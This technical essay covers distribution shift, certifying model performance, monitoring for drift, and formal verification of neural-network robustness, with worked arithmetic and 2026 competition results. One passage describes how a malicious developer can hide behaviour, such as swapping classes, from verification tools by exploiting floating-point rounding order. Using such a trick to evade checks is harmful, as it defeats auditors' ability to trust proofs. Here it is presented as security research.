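In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet, the standard benchmark for image recognition, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The models they tested lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy, but models that did better on the old images mostly did better on the new ones too. Researchers later saw the same pattern with many other changes in image data. When they plotted accuracy on the new data against accuracy on the old, the models fell close to a straight line. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) describes how this pattern, known as accuracy on the line, can be used to predict a model's accuracy after the data change.

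In 2021, Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues published WILDS, a collection of ten datasets with real shifts in the data, such as wildlife photographs from new camera sites. In one dataset, a model looked for tumours in tissue images. It was right about 93 per cent of the time on images from the hospitals in its training data, but about 70 per cent of the time on images from a new hospital.

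Newer models still lose accuracy. Earth-Shift, a 2026 benchmark by Kelsey Doerksen and Hannah Kerner, tests models that interpret satellite data on places, sensors and periods that were absent from their training. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that all eight models in that benchmark got worse by roughly 15 to 20 per cent, and that those trained on satellite data were no more robust than models pre-trained on ImageNet. It also found that good calibration on clean data did not reliably predict good calibration after a shift.

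Hospitals stain and scan their tissue slides differently, and models of tissue images pick up these differences along with the biology. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes an evaluation of ten such models by De Jong and colleagues. For nine of them, a slide's hospital could be predicted with 93 to 99 per cent accuracy, and the models tended to confuse slides from the same hospital. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), extra training to ignore stain and scanner raised every model's score on a measure of robustness across hospitals, towards about 0.9, with small losses in how well the models separated the tissue classes.

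Some shifts in data reduce a model's performance only slightly. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested models for spreadsheet-like data on home-equity credit, childhood lead exposure and voting. It measured performance by ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Models trained on real tables scored highest both before and after the shift, and lost only about 0.019 on average. But the other models lost no more than they did, so their lead after the shift came from their higher starting scores. An auditor therefore needs the scores from both before and after a shift to judge whether a model is robust.

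For language models, the available figures are harder to turn into a claim. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) fine-tuned open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on real prompts that people had sent to OpenAI's models. Each model was trained on prompts from one period, group of users or place, then answered prompts from another. A second copy, fine-tuned on prompts from the new setting, answered the same prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. Across 192 such settings, the copy trained on the old data lost 73 per cent of the comparisons on average. A model can lose most comparisons by a small margin and still give useful answers, so this result does not mean that accuracy fell by 73 per cent.

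Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) found in *OODBench* that ten models that answer questions about images did notably worse on objects that were out of place or looked unusual. But the researchers had chosen the test items partly because other image models gave them low scores. The drop therefore shows that cases that are hard for one model are often hard for others, but it does not estimate how much a natural change in the data would reduce performance.

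### Why passing several known shifts is not enough

Low error rates in tests at five hospitals do not limit how high a model's error rate could be at a sixth. The model could work on images from the scanner brands used at those five hospitals and fail on images from every other brand.

Data can also change more in use than they did in testing. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) trained a detector of AI-written text on nine kinds of writing and tested it on a tenth, repeating this for each of ten kinds. Performance dropped substantially every time. It dropped most when the detector was tested on an entirely different benchmark, so a developer who had tested only on new kinds of writing within one collection would have overestimated how well it would do there. The detector's confidence gave little warning. On 99.4 per cent of 10,000 texts of a kind missing from its training, it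 put the probability of AI authorship at 5 per cent or lower, or at 95 per cent or higher, so a rule to abstain when unsure would hardly ever have applied.

Accuracy on the line can't show that a system will work on changed data, because it is an observed regularity with exceptions. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored about 99 per cent at predicting the output of short programs. When the researchers altered the programs' inputs, GPT-5.2's performance dropped by about a fifth, while Gemini 3 Pro's did not drop. The alterations were artificial, but the results show that two models with similar scores on the original data can respond quite differently to the same change.

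Test results from several shifts support a general claim if the shifts are a random sample of those that matter. Suppose an auditor draws ten hospitals at random from a national list and the model passes at all ten. By the formula behind the rule of three, with hospitals in place of inputs, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the model would fail at no more than 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26 per cent, of the hospitals on the list. To lower this bound to 5 per cent, the model would have to pass at all of 59 randomly drawn hospitals. Testing more patients at the same ten hospitals would make each hospital's result more precise but would not lower the bound.

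*Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts* (2024) develops certificates of this type, including for cases where the new sites come from a somewhat different population of sites. Test sites are seldom a random sample, since developers use the hospitals that agree to take part, and nobody can draw a random sample of future years. Research groups also reuse each other's data. *Geospatial foundation models and deep learning for climate resilience* (2026) warns that many papers testing their models on the same flood still provide evidence from only one flood.

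### A bound for inputs that move a little

A mathematical bound can cover untested shifts, as long as they are small. Suppose only the inputs shift. Let g(x) be the system's expected loss on input x, where loss measures how wrong an output is on a scale from 0 to 1. If an error counts as 1 and a correct output as 0, g(x) is the chance of an error on x. The system's risk is the average of g over the inputs it receives.

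Assume that g changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two inputs. The size of the shift is its Wasserstein distance, ρ. To picture it, pair every patient in the old population with one in the new population, and choose the pairs so that the average distance between partners is as small as possible. That average is ρ. For an old patient x and their new partner x′,

g(x′) ≤ g(x) + L × (distance from x to x′).

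Averaging both sides over all the pairs turns g(x′) into the new risk, g(x) into the old risk, and the distance into ρ:

new risk ≤ old risk + Lρ.

This is called a transport certificate because it limits the harm from moving, or transporting, the old inputs to the new ones. With an old risk of 0.05 and L = 2, a shift of ρ = 0.02 gives a new risk of at most 0.05 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.09. Such a shift could mean that every patient's reading moved by 0.02, or that 2 per cent of readings moved by a whole unit and the rest stayed the same. In this example the bound is useful only if ρ is below 0.475, because at that point it reaches 1, and risk cannot exceed 1 anyway.

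The bound also depends on L being correct. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) proposes computing L from the loss function and the neural network, with the methods that researchers use to prove robustness to adversarial examples. These methods give an upper limit on how fast the network's output can change with the input. But g also depends on how fast the true odds of disease change with the input, and the network contains no reliable information about that.

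If a model classifies every patient as healthy, its output never changes, so an L computed from the network is zero, and the certificate would imply that no change in the inputs can increase the risk. But if 5 per cent of 40-year-olds and 30 per cent of 70-year-olds have the disease, moving the model from a clinic for 40-year-olds to one for 70-year-olds raises its error rate from 5 to 30 per cent, although only an input, age, has shifted. A valid L must therefore include an assumption about the disease as well as a calculation about the network.

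Cut-offs also cause problems. Suppose a model wrongly flags every healthy patient with a reading above 0.5. If everyone in a healthy population moves from 0.499 to 0.501, the error rate rises from 0 to 1, though ρ is only 0.002. No finite L allows for such a jump. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) avoids this by adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's performance over the noise, which makes g change gradually. The method produced certified accuracies for images whose colours had shifted, but these accuracies apply to the model with the noise added.

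### Who supplies ρ before deployment?

The certificate takes ρ as given. Long and colleagues note that conformal prediction and distributionally robust optimisation, which plans for the worst distribution in a chosen set, also need a known limit on the size of a shift to keep their guarantees.

Gokavarapu and colleagues estimate ρ in a worked example by comparing old inputs with a sample of new ones. This requires inputs from the new setting, which a developer may not have until the system is running there. The method is also practical mainly when each patient has few measurements, because the error in an estimated Wasserstein distance generally shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of patients and d the number of measurements. With ten measurements, halving the error takes about a thousand times as many patients.

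Could the developer forecast the shift from past data? Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, studied this for a world that switches between calm and crisis. If a share π of the training data comes from crises and a share π′ of the future does, then

future risk − old risk = (π′ − π) × (crisis risk − calm risk).

Suppose a hospital's model is wrong for 4 per cent of patients in normal times and 20 per cent during an epidemic. If epidemics make up 10 per cent of the training data and 40 per cent of next year's data, the error rate rises by 0.3 × 0.16, or 4.8 percentage points. The developer can measure everything in this calculation except next year's share of epidemic data. Poudel tested a penalty based on the same idea on 25 years of global stock indices. When the calculation used the share of crisis periods that actually followed,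 the penalty correlated with the models' losses in performance (rank correlation 0.729). When it used only the training data, from which the timing of the next crisis could not be predicted, there was no significant correlation.

A developer can avoid forecasting ρ by making it a condition of the claim. For example, the developer can claim that the risk is at most 0.09 at any clinic whose inputs lie within 0.02 of the test data. Each clinic can then check the condition before using the model by comparing its patient records with the test data, which requires no labels. The comparison cannot show that patients with the same readings face the same risk as before, so the clinic needs other evidence for that.

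The guarantee no longer holds at a clinic that fails the condition, but the model may still work there. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) examines models that give the same answer to every input very far from their training data. Their accuracy on such inputs is the share of cases for which that answer is right. In a dataset on forest types, this lowered accuracy after the shift. In a dataset on incomes, answering "low income" for all women was more accurate than the model's usual predictions, because fewer women in the data had high incomes.

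### Reweighting old test cases

Once inputs from the new setting are available, the developer can use them to correct the old test result. Under covariate shift, each old test case gets a weight equal to how much more common its input has become:

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x).

Suppose 80 per cent of the test patients were under 60, with an error rate of 3 per cent, and 20 per cent were older, with an error rate of 15 per cent. The overall error rate was 5.4 per cent. At a new clinic only 40 per cent of patients are under 60, so younger test patients get a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and older ones get a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3. The reweighted error rate is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 15, or 10.2 per cent.

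Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because it relies more heavily on fewer cases. The usual approximation for the effective number of cases is (Σw)² / Σw². With 1,000 test patients and these weights, it comes to 500. If the new clinic treats children and the test set contains none, there are no cases to reweight, and the developer has to collect some.

Label shift calls for weights based on the label instead, P_new(y) / P_old(y). The developer can estimate them without any new labels. Take the screening model that flags 90 per cent of sick patients and 10 per cent of healthy ones, and suppose it flags 26 per cent of patients at a new clinic. The share π of sick patients there satisfies

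0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.26,

so π is 0.2. This works only if the model still flags the same shares of sick and healthy patients. If a new scanner makes it flag more healthy ones, the clinic may mistake the scanner for an outbreak.

### A certified system under two kinds of shift

In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well such repairs work for systems that abstain when unsure. In their main shift experiments, the system had to work out what a user of a digital assistant wants. The data came from CLINC150, a public collection in which some requests are out of scope, meaning that they match none of the listed intentions. The researchers measured precision, the share of the system's answers that are right, and coverage, which here means the share of requests that it answers. The target precision was 0.90.

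To certify a confidence threshold, the developer counts the errors among the answers to a fresh labelled sample. The developer then uses an exact binomial test, which extends the rule of three to samples with errors, to check whether the error rate is below 10 per cent with the required confidence. Even when the data do not shift, certification can require many examples. If the true error rate is 5 per cent, the developer needs 179 answered examples for an 80 per cent chance of obtaining a certificate at 95 per cent confidence. Certifying 50 groups of requests at once takes 450 for each group. If the true error rate is 9 per cent, just inside the limit, each group needs 13,407. A stricter target can also reduce the share of requests that a system can answer. A language-model agent that chose software tools could answer 79 per cent of requests at a target precision of 0.80, but only 17 per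 cent at 0.90.

The researchers first created a label shift by raising the share of out-of-scope requests to 30 per cent. The share was 6.25 per cent in the pool they had drawn on for certification and 18.18 per cent in the dataset's official test set. With the old threshold, precision fell to 0.753, so about one answer in four was wrong instead of the permitted one in ten. Reweighting with the exact ratio of new to old requests restored precision to 0.935, but coverage was 0.455, so the system left more than half of requests unanswered. The researchers knew the exact ratio because they had created the shift. When they estimated it from data, as a developer would have to, coverage rose to 0.687, but precision was 0.867, below the target.

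The next experiment simulated concept drift by turning some of the system's confident correct answers into errors while leaving the requests unchanged. Reweighting by input did not help, because each input was as common as before and every weight was therefore 1. At a severity of 5 per cent, certifying again with new labels gave a precision of 0.913 at a coverage of 0.517. At 10 per cent, none of the repetitions produced a certificate, and the system abstained on every request. About a tenth of its confident answers were now wrong, which left almost no margin under the limit of one error in ten.

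A monitor also checked for the drift. It obtained labels for 5 per cent of the traffic and tested two signals at 40 points in time, with a correction for repeated testing. Its detection rate for a 2.5 per cent conditional shift was only 11.3 per cent within 2,000 probes, presumably meaning the share of simulated runs in which it raised the alarm.

The monitor was probably so slow because it had too few labels. At a labelling rate of 5 per cent, 2,000 probes yield about 100 labels if each probe is one request, and a 2.5 per cent shift adds at most two or three errors to them. A single test needs about 540 labels to distinguish an error rate of 7.5 per cent from one of 5 per cent, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detection. Collecting that many labels would take nearly 11,000 requests. A developer who relies on a monitor to catch small drifts should therefore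 state how many users the system will serve before an alarm is likely.

### What unlabelled inputs cannot reveal

Labels are expensive, so many monitors don't use them. They compare incoming inputs, or the model's outputs, with those from the test period and raise an alarm if they differ. Such monitors can detect covariate shift, but they cannot detect concept drift if the distribution of inputs stays the same. *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* (2026) gives a short proof of this limitation.

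Suppose a hospital adopts a treatment that changes which patients deteriorate but not the mix of readings patients arrive with. The monitor receives n independent inputs, x₁ to xₙ. The probability of this sequence is P(x₁) × P(x₂) × … × P(xₙ) under both the old treatment and the new one, because it does not depend on P(y | x), the probability of an outcome given a patient's readings. Any alarm rule based on these inputs therefore goes off equally often in both cases. If its false-alarm rate is 5 per cent, it will detect the change 5 per cent of the time, however many patients the monitor observes. Monitoring the model's outputs as well does not help, since an unchanged model computes them from the same inputs.

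*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirmed this in an experiment that changed only the relation between inputs and outcomes. None of the signals the monitor tracked changed at all, in any time window or in either of the two domains tested.

The proof does not cover other sources of information. A hospital usually knows when it has changed a treatment guideline, and it can check the model again at that point. Concept drift may also come with changes that a monitor can detect. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation, none of which was retrained or adjusted during the study. The systems did not sustain their performance from pre-deployment tests. Missing inputs and late data gave early warning, and the decline was more consistently associated with such workflow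 changes than with changes in the patients. These findings suggest what to check first, but a lack of alerts still cannot support a claim that the error rate has stayed the same.

Only labels can show that a system still works after its data change, and in medicine they are often late or misleading. If a model predicts death within 30 days, its labels are not complete until 30 days have passed. If a doctor responds to a correct warning and saves the patient, the record shows that the patient survived, so the warning looks like a false alarm. An auditor can reduce this problem by having specialists review a random sample of cases, including ones where the model gave no warning.

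Official incident reports do not fill the gap. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports about AI devices in the US Food and Drug Administration's database for tracking medical device safety. The database sorts events into malfunctions, injuries and deaths, and none of these categories fits well when a device works as designed but has become less accurate for a new group of patients. None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, so a regulator could not have used them to find the hospitals where a model had stopped working.

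## What does a proof of robustness to adversarial examples guarantee?

Unlike natural changes in data, adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker deliberately chooses to make a system fail, and the attacker needs to find only one. An estimate of how often the system fails on ordinary inputs is of little help, because the attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. A developer who claims robustness to adversarial examples has to prove that no alteration the attacker might choose will make the system fail.

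### The property and the perturbation set

The usual formal property is local robustness. As Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, define it, a neural network f is locally robust at an input x₀ with tolerance ε if every input x within a distance ε of x₀ gets the same class:

‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε implies class(f(x)) = class(f(x₀)).

The proof covers only the inputs within ε of x₀, which form the perturbation set. The set's shape depends on how the developer measures distance. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. Image files store each colour value as a brightness level from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to between 0 and 1. An L∞ radius of 2/255 therefore lets every colour value change by up to two levels. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared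 changes.

The same radius can allow very different changes under the two measures. A typical image from ImageNet has 150,528 colour values. Changing all of them by one level gives an L2 distance of √150,528 / 255, or about 1.5. An L2 radius of 1 therefore excludes some changes that no person would notice, but allows a single colour value to go from 0 to full brightness. A claim of robustness "at radius 1" is incomplete unless the developer names the measure.

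### Why a failed attack is not a proof

Projected gradient descent is the standard way to look for adversarial examples. It computes which small change to the image would most increase the network's error, makes that change, and repeats. Whenever a step leaves the perturbation set, it moves the image back to the nearest point inside the set. Any misclassified image it finds refutes the robustness claim, but as with adaptive stress testing, finding none doesn't prove the claim.

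An annual competition for verification tools, which try to prove or refute properties of neural networks, shows how much an attack can miss. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 60 problems, some with counterexamples that its designers deliberately made hard for standard attacks to find. The winning tool found 45 counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that attacks by projected gradient descent, found none, although it found 126 of the 127 known counterexamples on another image benchmark. A developer who tried only this attack would therefore have had no warning of the 45 counterexamples.

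By the earlier definitions, a program that outputs "robust" whenever its attack fails is complete but not sound, because it also accepts networks whose adversarial examples the attack missed.

### Bounding all the inputs at once

A proof has to cover infinitely many inputs without trying each one. The simplest method, interval propagation, replaces each input value with a range and computes the range of every later value in the network.

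Most of the networks in this field use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Consider a network with two inputs and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

A positive y means one class and a negative y the other. At the input (1, 0.5) the output is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. To prove that y stays positive when each input can change by up to 0.1, the tool proceeds as follows:

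1. x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies in [1.3, 1.7] and the difference x₁ − x₂ in [0.3, 0.7]. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged.
3. The output is at least 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and at most 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4.

Since 0.6 is above zero, no input in the set can change the class.

With a radius of 0.3, the sum lies in [0.9, 2.1] and the difference in [−0.1, 1.1]. ReLU turns the second range into [0, 1.1]. The output range is then [0.9 − 1.1, 2.1 − 0], or [−0.2, 2.1]. This includes negative numbers, so the proof fails.

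The network is nevertheless robust at this radius, because the smallest output it can produce is 0.4. The method got −0.2 by combining the smallest sum, which requires x₁ = 0.7, with the largest difference, which requires x₁ = 1.3. No single input can meet both requirements. Interval propagation ignores the fact that the two terms share their inputs. It is sound, since the true range always lies inside the computed one, but incomplete.

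### Splitting the problem into cases

The tool can finish the proof by considering inputs where x₁ − x₂ is positive separately from those where it is negative.

- If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, ReLU leaves the difference unchanged. The output is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 2 × 0.2 = 0.4.
- If x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, ReLU turns the difference into zero. The output is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.9.

The output is positive in both cases, which completes the proof. The split helps because the formula in each case is linear, so x₁ can cancel out.

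In this procedure, called branch and bound, the tool computes a bound, splits the problem if the bound is too loose, and repeats the process on each part. It stops when it has proved every part, found a real counterexample or run out of time. With unlimited time it is complete for ReLU networks, but the number of cases can double with every neuron whose sign is uncertain. A network with 300 such neurons could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance quickly.

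Better bounds reduce the number of splits. The leading tools keep track of linear formulas instead of bare ranges. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u):

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

In the example with radius 0.3, l is −0.1 and u is 1.1. Putting this line in place of the second ReLU gives

y ≥ 0.083x₁ + 1.917x₂ − 0.092,

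which is at least 0.35 over the whole set. The tool can therefore prove the claim without splitting. At a radius of 0.45, the same method gives a lower bound of −0.1 although the true minimum is 0.1, and the tool has to split after all.

### Lipschitz certificates

Another approach limits how fast the output can change. If the output f(x) changes by at most K for each unit of distance between inputs, K is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. The previous section used the same idea to limit the harm from a shift in the data. For a network with two classes separated at zero, an input with output f(x) can't change class within a distance of

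|f(x)| / K.

With more than two classes, the tool compares the predicted class with each of the others and takes the smallest radius.

A simple way to get K is to multiply together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch distances. In the two-input network, the first layer computes the sum and the difference, which stretches L2 distances by √2. ReLU never stretches them, and the final subtraction stretches them by at most √2, so K is 2. At (1, 0.5), the output is 1, so the certified radius is 0.5. A larger radius would be incorrect because the output is zero at (1, 0), which is 0.5 away.

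This L2 certificate also covers the earlier square with a radius of 0.3, whose corners are 0.42 from the centre. It doesn't cover the square with a radius of 0.45, whose corners are 0.64 away, although branch and bound can prove that case.

In most networks the product is far too large. A layer stretches some directions more than others, but the product is calculated as if a change were stretched as much as possible at every layer. If each of ten layers doubles the overestimate, the certified radius is about a thousandth of what it should be.

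In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoid this by building a network only from operations that don't stretch distances. Its matrices are orthogonal, so they rotate or reflect their inputs without changing lengths. It mixes information between neighbouring parts of the image by shifting some values sideways, up or down. It takes the absolute value of some numbers instead of using ReLU. K is then 1 for the whole network, and a single run gives both the answer and its certified radius.

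With this design, Hu and colleagues trained networks of one and two billion parameters on ImageNet. They measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the whole perturbation set is proved stable. The larger network gave these results:

| L2 radius for which it was trained | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy at that radius |
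|---|---|---|
| 36/255 (about 0.14) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The two rows come from separately trained models, so a developer can't advertise 57.0 per cent accuracy together with a radius of 1. Protection against larger changes lowered ordinary accuracy by 16 percentage points. The best conventional ImageNet classifiers are right more than 90 per cent of the time.

At radius 1, the earlier method in the comparison reached a certified accuracy of only 14.2 per cent. LipNeXt's improvement is smaller at radius 36/255, where a previous network with 86 million parameters had reached 40.7 per cent. That network was also trained on artificially generated images, which LipNeXt didn't use on ImageNet.

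### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with almost any classifier. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved its standard guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common class. The noise for each colour value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the most common class has a probability of at least p, and p is above one half, that class stays the most common within an L2 radius of

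σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and the radius is about 1.16.

The formula comes from the worst possible classifier, which has a flat boundary with the winning class on one side and all other classes on the other. If 99 per cent of the noisy copies fall on the winning side, the original image must be 2.326 standard deviations from the boundary. An attacker who moves the image straight towards the boundary has to cover that distance before the winning class loses its majority. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other arrangement of the classes lets an attacker succeed with a smaller change to the image.

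The formula is exact, but the system can only estimate a lower limit for p from a finite number of noisy copies, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. The arithmetic is the same as for a run of clean tests. To show that p is at least 0.99 with 99.9 per cent confidence, the system needs 688 copies that all get the same class, because 0.99⁶⁸⁸ is just below 0.001.

Even when every noisy copy of an image gets the same label, the number of copies limits the certified radius. With σ = 0.5 and 99.9 per cent confidence, the radius is 1.23 for 1,000 copies, 1.60 for 10,000 and 1.91 for 100,000. A developer could increase σ to get larger radii, but heavier noise makes the images harder to classify.

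Hu and colleagues regard these errors as unacceptable for security-critical uses, even though researchers usually keep the rate of false certificates below 0.1 per cent. That limit holds for every input, including one chosen by an attacker, if the system draws fresh noise each time. But the risk is greater in uses where an attacker can submit thousands of images, because one of them may eventually receive a false certificate.

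The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, which takes the vote. If a developer certifies that classifier but then runs the original network once per image to save money, the certificate doesn't apply to the answers users receive.

### Cost, scale and strength of the guarantee

| | Branch and bound | Lipschitz certificate | Randomised smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual perturbation set | L∞ | L2 | L2 |
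| Guarantee | Certain; complete for ReLU networks with unlimited time | Certain, but incomplete | Correct with a chosen confidence, often 99.9% |
| Cost per image | From under a second to many minutes, sometimes without an answer | One run of the network | Thousands to tens of thousands of runs |
| Scale | Up to 138 million parameters in VNN-COMP 2026 | Two billion parameters in LipNeXt | Almost any network that can classify noisy images |

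"Certain" here assumes that the verification software is correct and that the network computes with exact numbers.

An auditor who receives a finished network will probably have to use branch and bound or smoothing, because a useful Lipschitz certificate generally requires the developer to have designed the network for it. Branch and bound is the only one of the three that routinely produces counterexamples, so it can disprove a claim as well as prove it.

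### What the tools could prove in 2026

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes a competition that ranked seven tools. VNN-COMP 2026 ranked 13. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors, won both years. In the 2026 main track, it solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, producing 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

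Vibecheck came second. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. It solved 3,108 problems and received no penalties for wrong answers.

The networks ranged from a few hundred parameters to the 138 million of VGGNet-16, an image classifier from 2014. A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner proved all 18 properties of VGGNet-16, although some of these allowed changes to only one pixel. No tool proved any of the 45 properties for a set of traffic-sign classifiers with fewer than two million parameters, and the winner found counterexamples to 36 of them.

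The vision transformers, which belong to the same family as modern language models, were all very small. One benchmark has two, with two and three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Its designers reduced the number of layers and replaced one standard component to make verification easier. The networks classify small images from CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class dataset, with about 60 per cent accuracy. The winner proved robustness within an L∞ radius of 1/255 in 123 of 200 cases, with a time limit of 100 seconds per case.

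A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases in the benchmark, and the organisers awarded it full marks because nobody produced a counterexample. But the benchmark's designers had already removed every image on which their own attack succeeded, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools. ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks, so its result here needs independent confirmation.

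Researchers can make networks easier to verify by including the computed bounds in training, so that the network learns to keep them narrow. One of the organisers, Konstantin Kaulen, trained six image classifiers this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Tiny ImageNet, in the last two rows, is a smaller version of ImageNet, with 200 classes.

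| Images and L∞ radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

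When the verifier times out on an image, it hasn't established whether the network is robust on that image. In the first two rows, the normal network has the higher certified accuracy, but the wide one has more than twice as many unresolved images. If the networks were robust on all of their unresolved images, the true figures would be 72.6 per cent for the normal network and 74.6 per cent for the wide one. An auditor can tell from these results which network is easier to verify, but not which is more robust.

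### Verification tools that return wrong answers

The guarantee also depends on the verification tool, which may contain bugs. In the VNN-COMP 2026 verification competition, tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for an incorrect one. Eight of the 13 tools received penalties: Agate received 955, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN 1 each.

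These figures overstate the number of false proofs because they also include cases in which a tool correctly reported a violation but gave an invalid counterexample or none at all. Those errors wouldn't lead anyone to trust an unsafe network. Agate's developer attributes part of its poor result to a late bug in the code that wrote out the counterexamples.

Other errors come from the method itself. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches for the extremes and can report a proof if none it finds violates the property. Its developer acknowledges that these proofs are unsound because the search may have missed the true extreme.

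False proofs are hard to detect. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but there is no equally simple check for the answer "proved". When tools disagree, the organisers accept a reported violation only if the tool supplies a valid counterexample. If every tool wrongly reports a proof, the error goes unnoticed. Some benchmarks make such errors detectable by using problems with known answers. For one, Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 50 logical formulas that have a solution and 50 that don't, and encoded each as a neural network. All 14 of SuperSimple's penalties came from this benchmark.

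The organisers eventually aim to require tools to write out their proofs in a form that a separate program can check. An auditor would then need to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the tool that found the proof. Until then, an auditor can run two independently written tools and test both on problems with known answers.

### The network in the proof and the one that runs

Even a correct proof usually describes an idealised network that calculates with exact real numbers. Computers round the result of each operation, so the order of operations can matter. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. In a common number format, a computer that rounds down turns 2⁵³ + 1 into 2⁵³ and gets 0. If it subtracts 2⁵³ from itself first, it gets the correct result, 1. The order can vary with the hardware and software that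 run the network.

For an honestly trained network, rounding matters mainly when an output is very close to the boundary between two classes, but a malicious developer can use it to hide behaviour from a verification tool. Szász and colleagues built networks containing calculations whose results depend on the order or precision of the arithmetic. Such a network behaves normally in exact arithmetic, so a tool can correctly prove it robust under that assumption. When the network runs in the computing environment the developer has chosen, the calculation gives a different result and activates hidden behaviour, such as swapping the classes. All the verification tools the researchers tested were vulnerable.

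The proof has to cover the arithmetic of the deployed system, including every order of operations that may occur there. Using exact arithmetic in the verification tool wouldn't help, because the tool would still analyze a different function from the one that runs. Szász and colleagues argue that covering the deployed arithmetic takes considerably more computation, and they mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known limit, as a possible alternative.

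VNN-COMP's organisers have met this problem even though nobody was trying to cheat. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that violated a constraint very slightly, so one tool could score for proving a property and another for refuting it. In 2026 they reran every counterexample with one fixed version of the software used to run the network. If a counterexample worked only with a tolerance of 0.0001 on the output, the tool that found it got its points, but the result didn't count against tools that had reported a proof. The organisers acknowledge that the verdict in such borderline cases still depends on the software used.

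LipNeXt's certificate assumes that K is 1, but the training method approximates the orthogonal matrices and fully corrects them only after each pass through the training data. If 64 matrices each stretched distances by 0.01 per cent, K could reach 1.0064 and every stated radius would be up to 0.6 per cent too large. An auditor can check the assumption by computing K from the delivered model's parameters.

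### Inputs that were not in the test set

A proof of local robustness applies to one input, so a certified accuracy of 41.2 per cent, like the lender's rewritten claim, combines a proof for each image counted with a statistical estimate for future images.

If certificates are quick to compute, the system can produce one for each new input. The certificate is useful even if an attacker has already altered the image. Suppose the original image was within a distance ε of the one the system received, and the certificate for the received image has a radius of at least ε. The original then lies inside the certified set, so the system would have given it the same class. A system could refuse to answer whenever the radius is less than ε. The certificate still wouldn't show that the class is correct, since the network could have misclassified the original too.

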